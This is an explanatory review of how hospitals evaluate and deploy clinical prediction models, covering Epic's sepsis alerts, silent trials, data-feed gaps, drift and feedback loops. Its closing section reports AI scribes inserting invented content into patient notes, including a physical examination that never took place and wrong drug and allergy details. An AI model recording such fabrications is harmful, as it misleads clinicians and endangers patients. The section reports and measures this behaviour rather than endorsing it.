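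Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, found early evidence of a problem with the model in five Colorado hospitals. The model had an AUROC of 0.73 when judged against billing codes, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score. But patients' scores reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test. Part of the delay may have occurred because the model did not score patients in the emergency department.

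Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, a team at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

In Tech Brew's *Study* (2021), Epic said the evaluation lacked the "validation, analysis, and tuning" that hospitals need to do before using the model. Tuning the alert threshold could have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUROC. Singh accepted that Epic's figures were not wrong and attributed the difference to how each side defined sepsis and its onset.

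The model's performance also depends on a hospital's patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other serious illnesses were more common. The model's AUROC at one hospital, whether 0.63 or 0.83, is therefore a poor guide to its AUROC at another.

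A later evaluation, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), examined when the alerts arrived during 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, 3,180 never triggered an alert. Among the 2,253 who did, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The paper gives both 550 and 1,126 as the number of patients who developed sepsis within six hours after an alert, so it is unclear how often the alert gave a short warning. Doctors saw the alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis.

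### Scoring the model before the first order

None of these studies separated predictions made before clinicians acted from those made afterwards. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) separated them for the first version of the model, using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of these stays (4.9%).

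The researchers treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate measurement or a blood culture as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then took each patient's highest score within each of three time windows.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
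|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row can't be used to measure early warning because it includes scores from patients whom doctors were already treating for sepsis. The second row uses the standard method for evaluating such a model, and its result is consistent with the earlier 0.63 from the same hospital. In the third row, the model ranks patients no better than chance.

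The size of the drop depended on which order was used as the cutoff. The AUROC was 0.53 for predictions made before the blood culture order and 0.61 for those made before the fluids order. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection, so the model may have relied on that order or on other things staff did around the same time. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

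The record also contains less of everything earlier in a stay, which could explain at least part of the drop. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and drug orders on file when clinicians first acted, and 79 when the patients met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

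The Epic model lost 0.15 and the comparison model 0.09. These figures aren't enough to attribute 0.09 of the Epic model's drop to having less and earlier data and the other 0.06 to losing clinicians' suspicion. The comparison model may have used suspicion as well, because a worried nurse measures a patient's pulse more often. Yang and colleagues add that cutting off predictions at the first order also changes which patients remain and how far ahead the model has to predict. Still, the Epic model's greater loss suggests that it depended more on clinicians' actions and that sepsis was hard to predict at that stage from vital signs alone.

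### The second version

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version used Sepsis-3 as its label instead of billing codes. In company documents cited in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data and relying less on antibiotic orders. The model also changed from a logistic regression to a large set of decision trees. Its inputs still include clinicians' actions, such as giving drugs and performing procedures, as Dutta and colleagues note.

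By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version to predict sepsis in real time, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study evaluated the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. It defined sepsis by Sepsis-3 and counted only scores from before a patient met that definition. A second analysis counted only scores from before the first order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture. If no such order came before the patient met Sepsis-3, the cut-off stayed the same.

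| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before recognition, correct alerts | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, next four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

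The AUROC falls by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers remove predictions made after the first order. This is good evidence that the second version does more than follow those orders. It does not show that the model detected illness before clinicians first suspected it, because they may have suspected it before ordering anything.

The exclusions in the last row make the results look better than they would if all sepsis cases were counted. Epic advises against using the score in the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count (a routine test that includes the white blood cells), so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. They set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded cases counted as missed, sensitivity would fall from 60% to 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of these patients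 were probably so ill on arrival that staff would have noticed without a model, but a hospital still needs to know that the model will give no usable warning for them.

The difference between Michigan's AUROC of 0.80 and the 0.47 from the same hospital can't be credited to the new model, because the studies used different methods and patients. Kamran and colleagues used another definition of sepsis, counted fluids as a sign that clinicians had recognized it, and studied inpatients. The later study also included people who went home from the emergency department, which tends to raise the AUROC.

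Wong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running both versions on the same patients. In predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, the old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. The new version also did better in predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis.

Even this comparison doesn't show which change made the difference. Epic changed the label, the type of model and the inputs, and each health system also fine-tuned the new version on its own past patients. Nobody tested a version with only one of these changes. Using Sepsis-3 as the standard also favours a model trained to predict it over one trained on billing codes.

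The new version's alerts were live during the study while the old version ran silently, which could also have made the new version look more accurate. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires both, and the alert then counts as correct. This effect was probably small, because the old version had triggered alerts in the same workflow before the switch, and Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis afterward. The live alerts could still have changed when staff placed orders.

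### One score per stay or every score

The two PPV rows in the table differ so much because one is calculated per stay and the other per prediction. The model scores a patient every 15 minutes, or 288 times in a three-day stay. A per-stay evaluation usually uses only the highest score and checks whether the patient developed sepsis at any later point. A per-prediction evaluation checks, for every score, whether sepsis followed within a fixed time, such as four hours. If a patient who never develops sepsis scores above the threshold for five hours, that counts as one false alarm in the per-stay evaluation but 20 in the per-prediction evaluation.

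In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the same patients. They ran the second version silently, without fine-tuning, for 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals in 2024. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 (3.3%).

| | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
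| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

The per-stay method chose which scores to compare using information that a nurse reading a score wouldn't have, namely whether sepsis would follow and whether the score would be the highest of the stay. For a patient with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which left out any false alarms from days earlier. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, so many of them had few chances to trigger a false alarm.

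The researchers calculated the per-prediction figure by comparing patients at the same point in their stays. At every hour from the second onward, they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. They then averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

Using each patient's highest score can also lower a model's measured performance. In Kamran and colleagues' study, patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. A longer stay produces more scores, so the maximum is likely to be higher. This probably raised the maximum scores of patients without sepsis and may help explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5.

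The term "per prediction" also doesn't specify a single method. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for the next four hours, well above the 0.62 in Boston. Their hospitals had fine-tuned the model, the prediction window was shorter, and their paper doesn't describe averaging hour by hour as Tuttle and colleagues did. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap. Fine-tuning doesn't seem necessary for a good result per stay, though, since the untuned model's 0.86 is within the range of the four tuned sites.

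Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to interrupt staff less often. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC per prediction dropped to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, and muting then hides the alerts that come closer to onset. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV remained low.

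The figure a hospital should use depends on how staff respond to an alert. If they put the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, sepsis at any later point in the stay is relevant, and staff in the four health systems would have had to evaluate four to eight alerts to find one case. If a nurse goes to the bedside after every alert to look for sepsis in the next four hours, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts per case.

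*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) studied how to set alert thresholds using 85,160 encounters from eight New York hospitals, scored retrospectively with Epic's model. Once its analysis accounted for the limited time staff have to answer calls, an algorithm with a higher AUROC could bring less benefit than one with a lower AUROC.

### Choosing a sign of recognition

A clinician's recognition of illness can't be observed directly, so an evaluation has to rely on the first trace of it in the record. Yang and colleagues sort the possible proxies for recognition into four groups, and Keller's record contains an example of each.

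| Recognition proxy | Keller's record | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion written in a note | 01:30 | Staff write notes late or leave the suspicion out |
| Test order | Culture and lactate, 23:10 | Some wards order the test for everyone |
| Treatment | Antibiotic given, 23:50 | Somebody has already made the decision |
| Code or registry entry | Eleven days later | Coders assign it after the stay |

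A proxy that comes too late makes the model look better than it is. With the note as the proxy, an alert at 00:30 would count as an hour early, although Keller had already received an antibiotic. A routine test causes the opposite error. If a ward measures lactate in everyone on arrival, using that order as the proxy would discard nearly every prediction, including many that were truly early. Developers therefore need to find out why staff order each test. Kamran and colleagues found that 38% of lactate orders came from an order set, a ready-made group of orders that a clinician can place together, so ordering lactate was not always a separate decision.

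Even the earliest proxy in Keller's record, the culture order at 23:10, is late, because the nurse had already phoned the doctor and nobody recorded the call. An alert at 22:45 would come 25 minutes before the order but might still come after the nurse's call.

The time a patient meets Sepsis-3 is a particularly poor substitute for the time clinicians recognise sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). Eight cases are too few to establish a typical gap, and deciding on paper is easier than deciding on a busy ward. But in cases like these, a model could give a warning several hours before the Sepsis-3 onset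 time and still provide the doctor with no new information.

Moving the cut-off doesn't fix the label, because Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspects can't become a case. If a model flags that patient, the evaluation counts the flag as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study included only cases that clinicians eventually treated. The study can therefore measure whether a model detects sepsis earlier than clinicians do, but not whether it finds patients they miss altogether.

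### A procedure for testing early warning

Yang and colleagues propose an evaluation that begins with the intended use. The developer specifies the patients, the outcome, how far ahead the model predicts, how often it runs and whether clinicians are supposed to have recognised the problem by then. For Keller's ward, the model could predict sepsis within 24 hours, with a new score every hour, in surgical patients for whom nobody has yet ordered a culture.

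Next, the developer traces the most important inputs to their origins, checking whether each came from routine monitoring, a fixed protocol or somebody's suspicion of illness, and whether it will exist at the stage of care where the model will be used. Suspicion also affects how often staff take vital signs, so deleting orders from the inputs is not enough.

The developer then chooses a recognition proxy, such as the first culture order, before looking at any results, and evaluates only the predictions made before that event. This requires rules for handling routine orders and patients without the proxy event. The developer repeats the analysis with other plausible proxies and reports both how closely predicted risks match actual rates and how well the model ranks patients. If the results hold up, the hospital can conclude that the model predicts sepsis before the first culture order, but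 not that it does so before anyone is worried.

Some developers want to make the stronger claim that a model detected a change in the patient before the staff did. Yang and colleagues require such a claim to be tested against an independent judgement of when the change became recognisable. Reviewers look at the record as it stood at successive times, without seeing the model's scores or what happened later. They must also review patients who never fell ill and use criteria set in advance. For each patient whose condition changed, their judgements give *L*, the last time at which the record did not yet justify concern, and *U*, the first time at which it did.

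Suppose reviewers examine Keller's record every half hour. At 22:00 they find nothing unusual, because the nurse has not yet entered the 21:40 measurements. At 22:30 they see the temperature of 38.4 °C and the pulse of 112 and conclude that she is not recovering as expected. So *L* is 22:00, *U* is 22:30, and the proxy is the culture order at 23:10.

| Time of the alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|
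| 21:30 | A prediction, made before the record justified concern |
| 22:15 | Unclear, because it falls between *L* and *U* |
| 22:45 | Recognition of a visible change, 25 minutes before the culture order |
| 23:30 | After the clinicians had responded |

One well-timed alert proves little, because a model that alerts constantly will always alert early. Yang and colleagues therefore also ask developers to measure how well the scores agree with the reviewers' judgements across all patients, and how many false alerts the model raises per hour or day of patient care. The model should run silently during this test, because if doctors could see the alert at 22:45, it might prompt the culture order at 23:10.

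The procedure is still a proposal. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* contains formal arguments and no patient data, so it is unknown how often reviewers would agree or how much their time would cost. Reviewing every half hour of a three-day stay would mean 144 judgements for one patient. Yang and colleagues suggest reviewing only a sample, and they do not require the review for ordinary claims about predicting a future outcome. Scoring a model before and after a recognition proxy is simpler and needs only timestamps that most hospitals have. The studies of Epic's model did this for tens of thousands of stays.

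### When following clinicians is useful

A model that depends on clinicians' suspicion can still help them. Suppose doctors on several wards suspect sepsis in 12 patients and have ordered cultures for all of them, but intensive care has only one free bed. The model could rank the patients by how likely they are to deteriorate. Yang and colleagues accept this kind of ranking as a legitimate use, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also see value in quantifying a risk that clinicians already suspect.

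The evaluation has to match that use. A model may have a high AUROC across the hospital mostly because it ranks patients with a culture order above those without one. All 12 patients have a culture order, so the order can't help the model rank them. The hospital needs the AUROC and PPV among patients already under investigation, measured from the time of the order.

An alert can also speed up care after somebody has recognised the illness. An Epic spokesperson made a related argument in response to Kamran and colleagues, telling Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and reported better patient outcomes. At one of them, MetroHealth, emergency patients whose clinicians had access to the early warning system got antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital on average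 than patients who received usual care.

Because this study was randomised, it is stronger evidence of benefit than any AUROC. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians, so some of the gain may have come from getting drugs to patients faster, which would help even if the doctor already suspected sepsis. The result may not apply to a hospital where an alert only appears on a doctor's screen. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the Epic model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

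A model that follows clinicians can also mislead them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and gets a normal result. The doctor rules the condition out, but a model that has learned from the order may still report a high risk. A doctor who doesn't know where the score comes from may take it for a second opinion and order more tests, which then enter the record as further signs of concern.

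The same researchers suggest using such a model as a record of what clinicians appear to believe. After a scan for a blood clot in the lung, a model given only the doctor's actions might predict a low risk, while another model given the scan itself predicts a high one. Either the doctor has overlooked something or the second model has misclassified the scan, and in both cases someone should look again.

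An early-warning model's dependence on clinicians is most harmful where they are slow to recognize illness. Yang and colleagues point out that hospitals with few staff or limited access to tests may lack the inputs such a model relies on. If Keller had been on a ward where nobody could examine her until morning, nobody would have ordered a culture at 23:10, and a model that relied on that order would have given her a low score all night.

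## Running the model on live records and monitoring it

A model that has done well on old records still has to be connected to new ones. The developer built it from a research warehouse, a copy of the hospital's data that engineers tidy for researchers. The live program reads different tables, which nurses and doctors are still filling in.

### From the warehouse to the live feed

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, describe both routes at the University of Michigan's hospital. Entries typically took a day to a week to reach the warehouse, which is too slow for a daily score, so the team built a faster feed for drugs, vital signs and patients' locations. That feed lagged by less than eight hours, the length of a nursing shift.

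The two routes had to identify inpatients differently. In the warehouse, the researchers used a class code attached to each stay. That code can change during the stay, so the live program used the hospital's census instead. The routes also translated the same location codes differently.

Other differences come from entries that staff revise later. If a doctor orders ten days of an antibiotic for Ruth Keller and stops it on day three, the live feed will first show ten days, but the warehouse will later show three. At Michigan, the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. A test's name can also change when a first result leads to further testing. An input that depends on the flag or the old name stays blank in the live feed, and the model may treat the patient as normal or untested.

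Engineers can't fix changes in doctors' plans the way they can fix a mistranslated location code. The Michigan team replaced drug orders with records of drugs given, because staff often cancel or change an order but rarely change the record of a dose. The drawback is that a dose appears in the record later than the order for it.

### How much one model lost

The Michigan model predicts which inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, trained on hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. From July 2020 to June 2021 it scored patients every day, but clinicians did not see the scores. Ötles and colleagues later extracted the same patients' records from the data warehouse and scored them again.

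| Source of the inputs | Period | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | July 2019 to June 2020 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Warehouse | July 2020 to June 2021 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed | July 2020 to June 2021 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so a lower score is better.

The middle row makes it possible to split the loss into a part due to the passing year and a part due to the feed:

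0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

On these figures, the feed accounts for the whole drop in AUROC, and patients in the live year were slightly easier to rank. But that year had only 188 infections among 26,864 stays, and the 95% confidence interval for the total drop runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so chance could explain the drop. Part of the 0.016 may also reflect hindsight rather than a real loss, because the warehouse data included later revisions.

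To find the inputs responsible, the team took the live data from the first half of the study and replaced one group of inputs at a time with the warehouse version. Replacing drugs from earlier stays raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, more than any other group. The program had to combine the warehouse with the live feed to cover the most recent of these prescriptions. Replacing the vital signs lowered the AUROC by 0.003. Counting mismatches would have been less informative, since 77% of the inputs differed at least once and most of those inputs hardly affected the score.

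Outages also affected the live scores. The live program failed on 10 of 356 days. In 46 stays, the live and warehouse scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many of the failed days.

Most of the Brier score's deterioration, unlike the AUROC's, came with the new year and not with the feed. Ötles and colleagues call the model's calibration (how well predicted risks match actual rates) fair, which seems generous. A model that gave every patient a risk of 0.7% would have had a Brier score of about 0.007, so nobody should read the actual model's risk scores as probabilities. Although the AUROC had barely moved, PPV at the fixed alert threshold fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find one infection, compared with 28 a year earlier.

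### The steps of a silent trial

The Michigan study was a silent trial. In such a trial, the hospital first freezes the model, the preparation code and the alert threshold, and decides what result would be good enough and how long to run the trial. If Keller's hospital has 30 sepsis cases a month, a five-month trial would include 150 cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about six percentage points. In *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers models that predict deterioration in hospital, silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months.

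While the model runs, the program should save every score with the inputs that produced it, the time of the request and any failure. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds that the team should record how long each score takes and how often the model is used on a patient it was not built for.

In the first week, the team can compare each input's live distribution with its training distribution. For the invented sepsis model, the comparison might look like this.

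| | Training records | Live feed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 64 | 64 | No difference |
| No lactate result | 88% | 100% | The laboratory renamed the test |
| White blood cell count flagged high | 24% | 9% | Flags arrive hours after the count |
| Patients scored per day | 210 | 183 | The feed omits patients waiting for a bed |

Testing all 8,070 Michigan inputs for change at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 400 false alarms by chance. Ötles and colleagues used a stricter cut-off and found that 116 had changed between the two years, mainly drugs and hospital locations, probably because of the pandemic.

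A team cannot tell from a changed distribution alone whether the patients or the feed changed. If fewer patients have a high white cell count, for example, the ward may have fewer infections. The team can find out by scoring the same patients with data from both the live feed and the warehouse, as Michigan did. Because the patient and the model are the same, any difference between a patient's two scores must come from the data route. The team has to wait until the warehouse is reasonably complete before making this comparison. At Michigan, staff made most revisions within 30 days of discharge.

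Finally, the team compares the scores with what happened to the patients, overall and in subgroups, fixes what it can and runs the trial again on new patients. *The silent trial* shows why the second run is useful, using a model built to recognise blocked kidneys in infants from ultrasound images. The model's AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The infants' ages had shifted, the proportion of blockages on each side had changed, and the images were in a different format. After the developers corrected for these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

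Children's hospitals have also run silent trials of models that use records instead of images. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted length of stay at admission for 1,052 admissions over six months, with results calculated monthly. Silent trials have no formal guidance, and their terms and reporting vary widely, according to a survey cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review.

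### Photographs from Thai clinics

A silent trial can show whether the data arrive, but not how people will work with the tool. The best-known field study of this problem examined Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to Fudzilla, and wanted to screen 60% of those patients every year. Nurses normally photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics where the system read the photographs instead.

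The system rejected images below a quality standard that its developers had set using better photographs, and many of the clinics' images fell short. Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, but the patient still needs an answer. Suppose a system rejects the images of 200 out of 1,000 patients and reads 95% of the rest correctly. Then 760 patients get a correct answer, 40 get a wrong one, and 200 get none. An accuracy figure based only on accepted images would leave out those 200, just as some evaluations of Epic's sepsis model left out patients without an early blood count.

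*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed the earlier Thai study with a prospective study within Thailand's national screening programme. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an independent evaluation of automated readers on 20,258 consecutive screening episodes in England. Using consecutive episodes prevents a developer from picking the clearest images. The evaluation concluded that software could replace the first human reader at an acceptable cost, provided that people review every image the software classifies as diseased and a random 10% of those it classifies as healthy.

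That random 10% lets the programme monitor the software for years. If specialists looked only at images with suspected disease, they would never learn how many cases the software had missed.

### When the record system changes

Even a well-connected model can get worse over time as patients, care or recording habits change and live records no longer resemble the training set. Developers call this drift. In 2008, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC replaced the record system in its intensive care units. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045, and most other measurements also got new numbers.

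Public users of MIMIC can't study the effect year by year, because the dates are shifted. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the true years under a special agreement. They used the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict death in the unit. In one experiment, they retrained each model every year on all earlier records and tested it on the next year's patients. They did this first with the original 181 items, then with 68 groups formed by using clinicians' knowledge to merge items with the same meaning. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year.

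| Type of model | Original items | Grouped items |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a network built to handle gaps) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

These drops in performance occurred even though the models were retrained every year. When the first patients arrived under the new system, every training record stored heart rate under item 211, and none used the new item number, 220045. A year later, most of the training records still came from the old system. Only the GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Someone who knew that both numbers meant heart rate could have prevented most of the drop with an afternoon's work.

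The usual random split would have hidden the problem. With the original items, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 when patients from all years were mixed, but averaged 0.76 on future years. With grouped items, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85. A drawback of the grouping is that it puts blood sugar from a finger prick in the same column as blood sugar from the laboratory. Nestor and colleagues also had to define the groups by hand for this one hospital.

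Slower drift tends to make the predicted risks less accurate before it affects how the model ranks patients. Nestor and colleagues cite a study of kidney injury in which models largely kept their AUROCs over nine years while their calibration worsened, and Michigan's infection model did much the same within one year. The hospital may then only need to rescale the risks or move the alert threshold. Retraining changes every weight in the model, so the hospital ought to repeat the silent trial afterwards.

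How well retraining works in practice remains poorly documented. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found plenty of advice that hospitals should name an owner for each model and plan for its retirement, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models. In the review of deterioration models, only two groups had evaluated their model with the same measures before and after introducing it.

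### When staff act on the score

Once clinicians see the alerts, their responses change the outcomes the hospital uses to judge the model. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without an alert. Nurses respond to the alerts, and early treatment prevents half of those 40 cases. Twenty fewer patients deteriorate, but the PPV falls from 40% to 20% because the prevented cases count as false alarms.

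*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model that does harm. A hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects, so it treats only those predicted to live longest. The model learned from old records that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so these patients no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is withholding the treatment from patients it would have helped.

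As a hypothetical example, suppose half of 1,000 patients have fast-growing tumours. Of these, 40% survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. In the other half, 70% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy.

| | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alerts: patients who deteriorate | 58 | 38 |
| Deterioration alerts: AUROC | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Radiotherapy model: deaths within six months | 450 | 550 |
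| Radiotherapy model: AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would withdraw the alerts that helped 20 patients and keep the model that cost 100 lives.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once people act on it. They prove when such a model is also harmful, in a simplified setting where patients fall into two groups and the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. What a change in AUROC means then depends on the model's purpose and on the old practice.

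| New policy | Old practice | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

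The deterioration alerts belong in the table's first row and the radiotherapy model in its last. Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues produced harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, without unusually strong treatment effects. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table can't serve as a rule for reading a monitoring chart. It does show that the chart alone isn't enough to determine whether a model helps.

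Calibration doesn't show whether a model is useful either. The same researchers prove that, at least in their setting, a model whose risk estimates are accurate both before and after its introduction is useless for the decision. If 40% of flagged patients deteriorated before the alerts and 40% still do, responding to the alerts has not helped them. A useful model's predictions become less accurate once it is introduced, because staff prevent some of the deterioration it predicts.

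Retraining can then undo the benefit. In the new records, only 20% of the patients with the warning signs deteriorate, so a model trained on those records will estimate their risk at 20%. If the hospital alerts at 30%, the alerts for these patients will stop, nurses will no longer come early, and the risk will return to 40%. To avoid this, the developer has to include the staff's responses to alerts in the training data, or use data from comparable patients for whom nobody saw an alert.

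Withholding treatment can also keep an outdated prediction looking correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that threshold. Even if ECMO improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's records will never show it, because none of them gets the treatment.

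Comparing how patients fare, as the randomised trial of sepsis alerts at MetroHealth did, is therefore safer than comparing AUROCs. A hospital that can't randomise could introduce the alerts one ward at a time, though the wards may differ in other ways. It should still chart missing inputs, the number of alerts and how staff respond. Staff can use those figures to spot a broken data feed within a day, long before anyone knows the patients' outcomes.

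### Notes drafted by AI scribes

Software now also writes part of the record. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals that use Epic's record system had adopted such a tool by mid-2025, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), though not every doctor in a hospital that adopts one necessarily uses it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of doctors used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. In a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, the figure for scribes and similar listening tools was 29%. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that England's National Health Service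 has 27 scribes in use, none of them regulated as a medical device.

How often scribes make mistakes depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products, which produced 565 notes. Language models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of other model runs tried to refute each finding. In 31.3% of the notes, there was at least one error that the panel did not refute. Many of these errors concerned allergies and drugs. One note included a physical examination that described a rash, although the consultation was by telephone and the clinician had said aloud that an examination was impossible.

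The findings seem sound, since a doctor among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The rate is much less certain. When the team told the reviewing model to be lenient instead of strict, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. The consultations were recordings and written scenarios, many with actors as patients, and the products had no access to a patient record. Excluding the invented names and dates that a connected record might have prevented, the rate was 24.8%.

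Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes a test of 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, in which the humans' notes got better ratings.

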